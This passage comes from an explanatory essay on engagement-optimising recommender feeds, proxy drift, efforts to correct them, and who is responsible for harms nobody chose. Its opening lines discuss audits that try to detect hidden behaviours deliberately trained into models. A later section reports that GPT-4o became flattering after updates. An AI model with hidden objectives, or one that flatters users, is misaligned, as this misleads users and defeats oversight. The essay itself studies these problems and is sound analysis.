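Hidden behaviours were, however, harder to detect in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour than in models that had learned them from documents. Commercial systems learn mostly from examples of one kind or another, so these benchmarks may overstate how well auditors can detect hidden behaviours in them. In both studies, someone had also deliberately trained the objective into the model. A preference for angry posts that a model picked up from millions of users might instead be spread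 across the network in a way that no single component captures.

### Accountability without full disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who were computer scientists and lawyers, argued that an opaque system can still be held to account. They argued that disclosing source code is often unnecessary, because there are other ways to verify a decision, and often insufficient, because a reader can't tell from the code whether anyone ran it.

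One of their examples is the American diversity visa lottery, which randomly selects people who may apply for a visa. In 2011 the government had to cancel the results after a software error drew most of the winners from people who had applied in the first two days. Even publishing flawless code would not reassure a suspicious applicant, because officials could run it repeatedly until a friend won.

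Kroll and colleagues would instead have the agency publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule before the draw. The commitment keeps the rule secret but prevents the agency from changing it later. After the draw, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the result came from the committed rule without disclosing the rule. Applicants can then verify that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everybody.

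X could similarly commit to its weights and parameters each day and, on request, prove that a user's feed came from them. This would show whether X runs the model it says it runs, without exposing anyone's data. Computer scientists including Daniel Kang proposed this for Twitter's ranking model in 2023, shortly after the first release.

Such a proof shows little about whether the rule is good. A feed that served ragebait to everyone under the same committed weights would pass. In principle, a company could also prove that its model has a desirable property, but someone would first have to define that property precisely, and there is no agreed definition of an unbiased feed. Kroll's method is therefore much better at guarding against secret exceptions than against a bad proxy that the company applies consistently.

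In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) raise different objections to relying on disclosure. They argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that understanding it doesn't give them the power to change it. Disclosure can even bury the important facts in a mass of material or leave individuals to do regulators' work. A system may also change before anyone has finished studying it. They would rather examine how software, users and institutions behave together than search for the truth inside the code.

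Much of this applies to X. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, and X revised the weight it gives "not interested" twice in the ten weeks that followed. The report from Under the Hood is a technical file that many users will need a chatbot to interpret, and nobody at X has to respond if a user objects to something in it.

But Ananny and Crawford's argument has limits, because published weights can let outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. When X's former head of product wrote that the company had given its reply predictor a 15x boost for friends' posts, outsiders could check the published weights and find that the boost was smaller.

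A simpler objection to the claim that opacity prevents accountability is that people make the most important choice, which proxy to optimise, outside the model. They usually record it in a design document, a configuration file or the minutes of a meeting. Narayanan reconstructed Facebook's engagement weights from leaked documents without seeing any model parameters. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the fault in the hospital software to its prediction target, cost, without needing to understand how the model made its predictions. In the UnitedHealth case, the court ordered the company to disclose what it wanted the program to achieve but let it withhold the source code. An investigator who wants to know why a feed is full of quarrels could learn more from the email that set the weight for replies than from the network that predicts them.

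This objection seems right about the proxy and its weights. The public doesn't know them because companies keep them secret, and a company can publish them in an afternoon, as X did in August. A company that calls its system too complex to explain is usually talking about the learned behaviour, and that complexity doesn't excuse refusing to say what it trained the system to do.

The records are less useful for understanding the learned behaviour itself. They may contain experimental results that can show whether managers knew about a harm and carried on, but a company can disclose only what it has measured. If the law requires companies to hand over their findings but not to test for harm, a company that suspects its feed is harmful is safest not testing it.

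## Can the objective be corrected once the drift is known?

A company that finds its proxy drifting can change the signal weights, choose another proxy, or limit how strongly the system optimises the old one. Facebook and YouTube have replaced their main measure, and leaked documents describe Facebook's change in unusual detail.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over professionally made content. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a second motive, based on internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and managers feared that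 users would eventually leave.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful and used the answers to help set the weights in its new proxy, according to KVIA. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

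The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Its effect on well-being, the stated goal, was harder to detect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent.

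Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a post mocking white people had attracted 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Both had reasons to complain, but Facebook's researchers also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content unusually common among reshares. People were surveyed about which comments they valued before a comment counted for as much as 30 likes.

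The emoji reactions became the most notorious part of the formula. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced their weights, measured in likes:

| | "Love" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that this headline was misleading, because Facebook had raised the weight of all five new emojis, not just anger. The objection is fair, and angry reactions were also rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions were worth only about 3 per cent as much as likes in total. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the emojis different weights that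 year, and the company decided against it.

When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The fix required changing only one number, but Facebook took more than a year after the earlier finding to make it.

Delays like this were partly due to how managers judged repairs. In April 2020 the integrity team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov. MSI was the formula's own score for meaningful social interactions, so a repair to the formula had to avoid materially lowering that score.

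Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team was there to limit the damage. Both points are reasonable, though the second is also an argument for approving that team's fixes.

### YouTube from clicks to stars

YouTube used to recommend videos by how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it. In March 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. Businessworld reports that views fell by almost 20 per cent in a day, but that watch time rose and most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. Creators responded to the new measure, as they did on Facebook, but on YouTube the result was less clickbait.

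The move also served the company. YouTube (2012) told creators that it had a lot of growing to do, since the average household watched several hours of television a day.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people spend time on videos they do not value. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender, admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only time spent on videos rated four or five, which it calls "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, according to YouTube. Because some viewers are delighted by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, human evaluators now also judge whether videos are authoritative or close to breaking the rules, and another model extends their judgements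 to the whole site.

YouTube kept adding proxies as it discovered what the existing ones omitted. Regular revision can prevent the collapse in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but YouTube's revisions aren't proof that viewers are better off, because most of the evidence comes from YouTube and much of it is about watch time.

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

Companies can also leave the objective unchanged and try to counteract its effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms, whose users spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

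For a week in spring 2022, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users. The bonus ended for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the users given the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent in the group assigned to the campaign. The platform had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos it shows a user in a day. After the campaign, overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, while late-night use was 6.9 per cent higher in the first week and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth.

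The researchers estimated that late-night use rose by 92.85 per cent among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. They calculated this by dividing the increase in those people's viewing by the average user's late-night viewing. Anyone who receives a reminder is on the app after 1 a.m. and probably watches more than average at that hour, so the rise relative to their own habits was smaller.

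Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities rarely shows them celebrity content, so it gets little evidence that its estimate is wrong. The reminders supplied that evidence. When users responded, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and gave them a more absorbing feed, which remained after the bonus ended.

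The feed changed in a way that fits this account. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most space, while books, cars and current affairs lost some. An effect of persuasion or novelty should have faded sooner and would not obviously have rearranged the feed. Users also became more likely to watch recommendations of almost every kind, whereas if the celebrities had acted as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been mainly in related videos. Viewing of live streams did not increase, although it might have if users had simply come to like the app more.

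Some of the evidence is weaker. During the campaign, the share of the feed given to games rose by 3.9 per cent and the share given to celebrity entertainment by only 1.5 per cent, which would be odd if the system had detected users' taste for celebrities. Later viewing might also have changed the mix by itself, if people watch different things at 3 a.m. The theory predicts the largest changes among users who previously saw a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

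A company could find out whether retraining causes the rise in late-night viewing by freezing the recommender for half of the users who get the reminder. If their late-night viewing rose as much and for as long as the other half's, retraining could not be the cause.

The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, and people may have enjoyed the extra videos, but the campaign was meant to send them to bed. If Luo and colleagues are right, it failed because the platform still ranked videos by predicted engagement, so every response to the reminder became training data for keeping people watching. The only hint of success was that late-night use was about 2 per cent lower with the campaign among people who had not used the app late at night in the previous week, and this difference could easily be chance.

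### Quality scores and surveys

Changing the objective itself is more promising. An operator can add a quality score to the ranking formula. This score is a judgement about a post that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as whether it is clickbait. Paid raters judge a sample of posts, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the best evidence, a long Facebook experiment in which some users' ranking had fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, so an ordinary test would have favoured removing the quality terms. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than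 recovered after three months.

Quality scores lose the operator some engagement at first, and they make the raters' guidelines a new proxy that creators can learn to satisfy. Operators can avoid relying on raters by asking users in surveys whether a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

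However, the predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, the top-scoring post out of 1,000 would on average be worth only 0.65 standard deviations more than a random one, compared with 2.3 in the earlier example. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer surveys regularly, since volunteers tire of them and are not typical of other users.

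Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. People give nearly everything four or five out of five, and a company can try different questions until one supports what it already wanted to do.

### Return visits

Many companies would rather optimise for retention, meaning whether users come back. Pinterest trained its ranking system to predict which images people would return to, and tested it for two months in 2025 on about 12 million users per group. Clicks on revisited images rose by around 1 per cent, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025).

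Return visits are rare and slow to observe, so companies look for early actions that predict them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring in depth predicted retention well, while the amount of browsing was often misleading. The evidence is observational, and people who save items may simply be keener users.

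In the two-selves model, the decision to open an app is better evidence of welfare than the length of a session, so retention is probably a better proxy than viewing time. The operator already wants users to return, so adopting this measure would require little sacrifice, but that is also a reason for caution. People return out of habit or because their friends are there, and a company judging the sleep campaign by retention might well have called it a success.

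### Agreement between opponents

Instead of counting approval, a system can look for approval from people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes does this for the explanatory notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts. In early 2022 the company stopped displaying notes by majority vote and began fitting a model to the volunteers' ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

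Suppose nine in ten raters lean left, and all of them approve of a note that every right-leaning rater rejects. The old rule would have displayed the note, because it required only 84 per cent approval. The new model attributes the split to the raters' political leanings, so the note gets a low helpfulness score and stays hidden. A note gets a high score when raters on both sides like it.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch. Raters divided less cleanly into two camps afterwards, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 per cent. The researchers suspect that the rise is a side effect of another proxy. New volunteers must earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdict, and rejecting a flawed note takes less work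 than checking a good one. Independent evaluators rated notes from after the switch more highly, but the difference was not significant in a sample of only 160 notes. The platform also changed in other ways at the same time, so the comparison can't establish cause.

Requiring agreement from both sides limits how many posts are corrected in time. Only about 13 per cent of posts that receive a note ever display one, and it appears on average 26 hours after the post. Half of all reposts happen within about six hours, so if reposting fades at a steady rate, about 95 per cent of reposts have happened by hour 26. Agreement is also scarcest on the topics where it would be most useful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams easily win support from both sides, but notes about elections and Gaza do not.

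*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not win more agreement across groups in four collections of statements from Pol.is, an online consultation tool. Critics might otherwise expect a system that rewards such agreement to favour vague statements, since few people object to them. There is less evidence on whole feeds, though the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, some of which favoured content that wins agreement across groups, slightly reduced polarisation and had small and mixed effects on time spent.

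### Editorial targets

A newspaper can decide what mix of news, sport and opinion it wants and adjust its recommender to match. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS that does this without retraining the model. It multiplies each article's predicted probability of a click by

target share of its category / current share of its category

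and rescales the results. If sport has 30 per cent of the recommender's predicted clicks and the editor wants 15, every sports article's probability is halved before rescaling. A dial between 0 and 1 sets how much of the correction to apply.

On data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, using NAILS to match the mix of categories that editors had put forward made predictions of readers' clicks slightly more accurate. Giving all categories equal space generally made them less accurate. NAILS moved individual readers' lists only slightly towards the target mix, while an older method, CaliRec, brought their top ten articles far closer to it. Nobody has yet tested NAILS on live readers.

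The new proxy is the category label, which does not measure an article's quality. An operator could meet a target for political news with ten stories about the same gaffe. Targets do have the advantage that outsiders can count articles to check whether the operator met them, although a social media company would first have to admit to having an editorial view.

### User controls

Operators could also let users say what they want. In the platforms' experience, only a few per cent of users use such controls, so the default matters more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

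Language models make richer requests possible. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), participants in a small study valued being able to describe the films they wanted and did not report significantly more effort. Meta has built a larger system, which Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe. A language model keeps a written profile of what the user has asked for, scores each post against it, removes those that clash and ranks the rest by

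α × match with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

In a live test lasting several months, Meta gave users buttons with suggested reasons for disliking a post, but no free-text option, and used their feedback to change the ranking. Users disliked 2.74 per cent fewer posts and dismissed 1.70 per cent fewer. When Meta added the buttons without changing the ranking, neither figure improved significantly, so the benefit came from acting on the feedback.

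Meta, not the user, still sets α, and a low value would give users' stated wishes little effect. People who never state a wish get the ordinary ranking, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Platforms can help them by learning from those who do complain. When Facebook added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking in 2022, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Groups can abuse this by coordinating to report their opponents' posts, so some platforms cap the effect of such signals.

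### Limits on optimisation pressure

If the operator can't fix the proxy, it can optimise for it less aggressively. Facebook discovered in 2019 that it had no limit on ranking scores. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted harmful posts by halving their scores, which moved an ordinary post far down the feed but left a billion-point post with 500 million, still at the top. A ceiling on scores would have made this demotion effective. Facebook had also given live video a weight of up to 600, and cut the maximum to 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

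A cap gives creators no new measure to chase, though someone has to set the cap. It helps most against heavy-tailed errors, where the formula hugely overrates a few posts. It helps much less if the formula favours the wrong posts at every level.

Operators can also drop a signal altogether, as the European Commission has asked TikTok to do with viewing time. In 2021 Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. The most drastic limit is a chronological feed, which in the 2020 experiment cut the time users spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent.

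### A measure kept for checking

All of these corrections can drift in turn, so an operator needs some measure of users' interests that it doesn't optimise. YouTube withholds some survey answers from training to check whether the model predicts star ratings accurately, but this doesn't test whether ranking by predicted ratings is good for viewers. To test that, a company has to ask a random sample of users about something outside the formula, such as whether they regret the time they spent or have been bullied. Meta has run a regular survey of this kind, asking users what bad experiences they had in the past week.

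The check should also cover people the correction might hurt. When the job site Wantedly Visit tested recommendations designed to keep job-seekers from leaving, its researchers separately tracked whether employers left, according to *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026).

Broad measures such as well-being and polarisation are hard to shift by changing how content is ranked. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effect is typically less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Large platforms can run experiments that large, but smaller ones may have to settle for narrower questions.

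A check can also become a target when managers use it to choose what to launch, as can happen with usage for a chatbot. If they test 20 versions of a feed and pick the one with the best survey result, part of its lead will be luck. It is safer to use the survey only to block harmful changes, and to collect fresh answers after the launch.

Even a good check has no effect unless someone who can change the ranking is required to act on its results, as Facebook's delay in dealing with angry reactions illustrates.

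## Who is responsible when nobody chose the harm?

Facebook's managers had at least heard about the angry reactions. In other cases, nobody seems to have chosen the harm. OpenAI's engineers did not set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and each change had looked like an improvement. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible when a learned system does harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

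### The argument for a gap

The best-known version is from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, we blame the user, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual, even an unwritten one, tells the user what the thing will do. It passes control from maker to user, and responsibility goes with it. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The argument then runs as follows:

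1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on experience it gathers in use, and it stores what it has learned in a form that people can't read.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

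The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so he expects more and more cases like this.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and adjusts itself to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so he thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer.

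But somebody chose to make the lift minimise overall waiting time as a proxy for good service. Suppose the lift serves 1,000 people who wait 30 seconds on average. Leaving one of them for half an hour raises the average by less than two seconds, so a system that minimises only the average will do little to avoid it. An engineer could have foreseen that such a lift would eventually strand somebody, and could have added a limit on the longest wait. Step 3 is true of this executive on this day, but not of stranded passengers in general.

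Matthias anticipates something like this reply. He says that statistical knowledge about lifts doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with the question of responsibility. That seems wrong, because we blame a factory owner who pours solvent into a river even if the owner doesn't know who will fall ill. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without warning of its dangers, but he calls this "a different point", though it is the main issue for systems that optimise a proxy.

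### Four places where blame gets lost

Eight years before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had offered a less exotic explanation of why nobody answers for what computers do. In her view there usually are people to blame, and four barriers keep others from finding them:

- **Many hands.** Outsiders can't tell which of the many contributors caused a fault, a problem that Bovens also describes.
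- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, like bad weather.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer and stop looking for the person behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights over their software while their licence terms disclaim the damage it does.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revises Nissenbaum's list for machine learning. The problem of many hands has become worse, because a small firm may build its product on a model that many people at a large company helped to make. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem.

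Bugs have changed more since 1996. A developer who called an error inevitable then was often just making excuses, whereas any statistical model will make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. It will be wrong about roughly 60 patients in every 1,000, and if one of them complains, the developer can reply that the model is performing as promised. If the patient won't accept an average as an excuse for a missed tumour, the developer can call that miss a bug. Either way, the developer leaves out that somebody decided 94 per cent was good enough to launch.

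Mathematics also makes a respectable scapegoat. When journalists reported racial bias in the risk scores of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, it replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one by which its tool looked unbiased. This may be true, but a person still has to choose between the definitions. Cooper and colleagues even object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", since algorithms can't owe anybody anything. (This is a little hard on Kroll, whose paper of that name is about checking up on officials.)

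They recommend strict liability for harms that many people contribute to. Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays for it, and nobody has to prove fault. Victims get compensation even if it is never settled who was to blame.

Nissenbaum's account fits the facts of the GPT-4o update better than Matthias's. On her account, somebody approved launch tests that didn't measure a risk staff had already discussed, whereas on his, nobody could have predicted how several harmless-looking changes would combine.

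### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and it makes no sense to blame machines, then nobody is a fitting target for blame, and demanding a culprit is as misplaced as it would be after an earthquake.

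The second half of this argument is too quick, because something has been lost even if the demand is misplaced. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that people who can always escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and their victims are less likely to get compensation. Unlike an earthquake, a system that optimises engagement can also earn advertising revenue for the company that runs it.

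Tigard is more persuasive about the purpose of blame. *Find the Gap* quotes his observation that we often hold people to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past", whether or not they deserve to suffer. If that is the purpose, we should look for someone who can change the system now, and such a person nearly always exists.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever patient she chooses, and letting a machine decide may spare her some of the burden. A feed is rarely such a case, because a company that weighs its users' sleep against its advertising revenue faces a conflict of interest rather than a tragic choice.

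Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the word "responsibility" covers at least four things, so there can be four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | At least one person who knows the system's limits and accepts that others may blame them |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Users who understand how the system works and what their own part is |
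| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | Contractors who can't or won't say why a welfare system failed | Officials who understand the system well enough to answer for it |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | A manager who sincerely believes that side effects are not her concern | Knowledge, motivation and enough power to act |

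This is why single remedies fall short. Software that explains its outputs may help the doctor talk to her patient. It helps less with the car crash, because experts' ability to explain the crash months later doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. Strict liability compensates the victims, but a rich company may absorb the cost, and the law can't act on careless work that happens to do no provable damage.

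They also use Matthias's strongest premise, unpredictability, against him. A manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is, they argue, culpable for that decision. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say over the launch.

### Answering for the choice of proxy

The same reasoning applies to anyone who chooses a proxy. If a manager selects a measure, sees evidence that optimising it causes a certain kind of harm, and carries on despite having a workable alternative, the manager is answerable for harm of that kind, even if nobody foresaw any particular output. Porter reaches a related conclusion in a thesis on autonomous systems, treating their use as delegation and tracing responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who delegated.

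Someone can be answerable for a harm without being guilty of it. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm is entitled to ask the designers why they did this, and the designers have a good answer.

Nightjar, an invented company, runs a video app with 2 million users. It ranks videos by predicted viewing time because people who watch more also tend to come back. Some users lose sleep because they stay up watching. Nobody at Nightjar picked the videos that keep them up, and no engineer could have predicted which ones would.

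In its first year, Nightjar is fairly close to the case Matthias had in mind. Its managers control the measure but don't know about the harm. They still owe users an explanation of why they chose viewing time and how they checked it. How much blame they deserve depends on how easily they could have found out. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow has already admitted to the late nights, so a company launching today could hardly claim to be surprised by the harm.

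Nightjar then runs a study. For three months, 100,000 randomly chosen users get a gentler ranking that ignores viewing time after 11 p.m., while another 100,000 keep the usual one. Of those with the usual ranking, 12 in every 1,000 report that the app regularly makes them lose sleep, compared with 7 in every 1,000 of those with the gentler one. Across all the app's users, the difference of 5 in 1,000 comes to 10,000 people. The gentler ranking would reduce viewing by 3 per cent, and after reading the study the managers keep the usual one.

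They still can't name any of those 10,000 people, but they now know what the harm is, roughly how many people it affects and how to prevent it. They therefore meet Matthias's own conditions of knowledge and control. Leaving the ranking alone was an ordinary decision that people made in a meeting.

The managers might have a defence that a forum could examine. Perhaps the gentler ranking showed teenagers more videos about dieting, or perhaps the sleep question was badly worded and they had ordered a better study. "The algorithm is too complex for anyone to predict" would not be a defence, because the study had predicted its effect quite well.

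Individual users, however, would struggle to prove that the ranking harmed them. Of every 12 who lose sleep under the usual ranking, about 7 would have lost it anyway, so the chance that the ranking made the difference for any one of them is only 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent. If each user had to show that the ranking more likely than not made the difference, all 24,000 who lose sleep would fail, although Nightjar's choice harmed 10,000 of them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a company owes an account to everyone it exposed to a risk or only to those it hurt. Because individual complaints would all fail at Nightjar, the account has to be owed to the whole group.

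Nightjar could have avoided responsibility by never running the study, so the argument must also cover decisions not to look for harm. A manager who cancels the study after an alarming pilot has chosen not to know and should answer for that. But no company can test for everything, so the duty to look must have limits. It could reasonably cover harms that users keep complaining about and harms that similar companies have already found.

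Matthias is right that no one is to blame for the remaining harms, which nobody had reason to suspect. But this responsibility gap lasts only until a competent operator would have noticed the harm, so operators have a much better excuse in a product's first months than in its fifth year.

### Blaming whoever is nearest

At a real company, knowledge and control may belong to different people. Nightjar's researcher knows about the lost sleep but can't change the ranking. The chief executive can change it but never read the study, and the head of product read the summary and didn't pass it on. Perhaps none of them had both the knowledge and the power that blame requires, although the company as a whole plainly did. A forum can treat the company as the actor. Nightjar could also prevent the problem by naming one person who must read such studies and has the power to change the ranking.

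Without such a person, blame tends to fall on somebody junior. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over what the machine did. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In the cases she describes, a person takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. The Observer's examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

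Such cases can easily arise when software recommends and a person formally decides. If the plaintiffs are right that UnitedHealth threatened employees with dismissal, the employees who formally decided could disagree with the software only by risking their jobs. To find out whether operators had real control, an investigator could ask how long they had for each case, what they could see besides the score, how often they overruled it, and what happened to those who did.

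Users can end up in the same position. Cooper and colleagues describe companies that blame customers for misusing a product whose design misled them, citing accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example. A company that runs a feed can similarly say that people only see what they click on. That is partly true, but the company sets the signal weights and users can't see them.

Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control excuses the employee with a quota and the user with a phone far more convincingly than it excuses companies, although people usually cite it in defence of companies. It also suggests that responsibility lies with whoever set the quota.

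### Could the system answer for itself?

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* describes the usual assumption that technology is "a-responsible", meaning that it can be neither responsible nor irresponsible, so only humans can be responsible. Some philosophers disagree. According to Danaher, Christian List has argued that we might treat some AI systems like group agents such as companies, which we already hold responsible although they have no minds in the ordinary sense.

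Whether it makes sense to hold an AI system responsible depends on what we want from a responsible party. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some writers in this debate ask whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others ask whether it can be obliged to explain and justify its conduct. We might also want correction, which is different from both.

Correcting the system is the easiest response, because it requires only that somebody can change the system and check that the change worked. But correction does not make the system accountable, and it has no consequences for the managers who chose its target and may choose the next one.

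To explain its behaviour, a system would have to give an account that matches what actually caused it. A ranking model produces only numbers. A chatbot can produce fluent reasons, but their fluency is not evidence that they match the cause. *Should Care Robots Answer?* sets a higher standard, which includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards, and finds that care robots are currently limited in meeting it. Researchers may well build models that report their own workings reliably. Such reports would be valuable evidence, but they would not justify the company's choices. Nightjar's model might explain perfectly that it ranked a video first because the viewer would probably watch to the end. The people who decided that viewing time should matter more than sleep would still have to justify that decision.

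Sanctions are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an AI system, because they work on something that has interests and will change its behaviour to protect them. A low reward in training does change a model's behaviour, but this corrects the model rather than sanctioning it. Deleting the model costs its owner money but, as far as anyone knows, does not harm the model. Companies have no feelings either, but sanctions can work on them because they own assets that the people who run them want to keep.

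A legislature could give an AI system assets too. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a form of "electronic personhood" for robots. Suppose Nightjar's ranking system became a legal person with a fund of £1 million, and a court found that it had caused £50 million of damage. If the system alone were liable, its victims would recover 2 per cent of their losses and Nightjar would keep its profits. Unless the law also made the owner liable for the rest, the system's personhood would mostly protect its owner.

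### Who may decide what the goal is?

Nightjar's managers could also say in their defence that the app exists to entertain people, that it does so, and that nobody made them responsible for users' sleep. To reject this defence, a forum must be able to say that sleep counts, which raises the question of who has the authority to decide what the system is for.

In some of the earlier cases, someone had already set the standard for judging the system. UnitedHealth's contract promised to pay for medically necessary care, so the company can't defend a denial by saying its real goal was shorter stays. Feeds rarely have a comparable standard.

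The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that accidents for which nobody is to blame are acceptable if engineers have made the risk "as low as technologically feasible", just as we accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally fail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves a moral question to technicians, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect. They point out that courts used to let medical opinion settle whether a doctor had been negligent, but have been moving away from this because that opinion sometimes reflected the profession's interests more than the public's.

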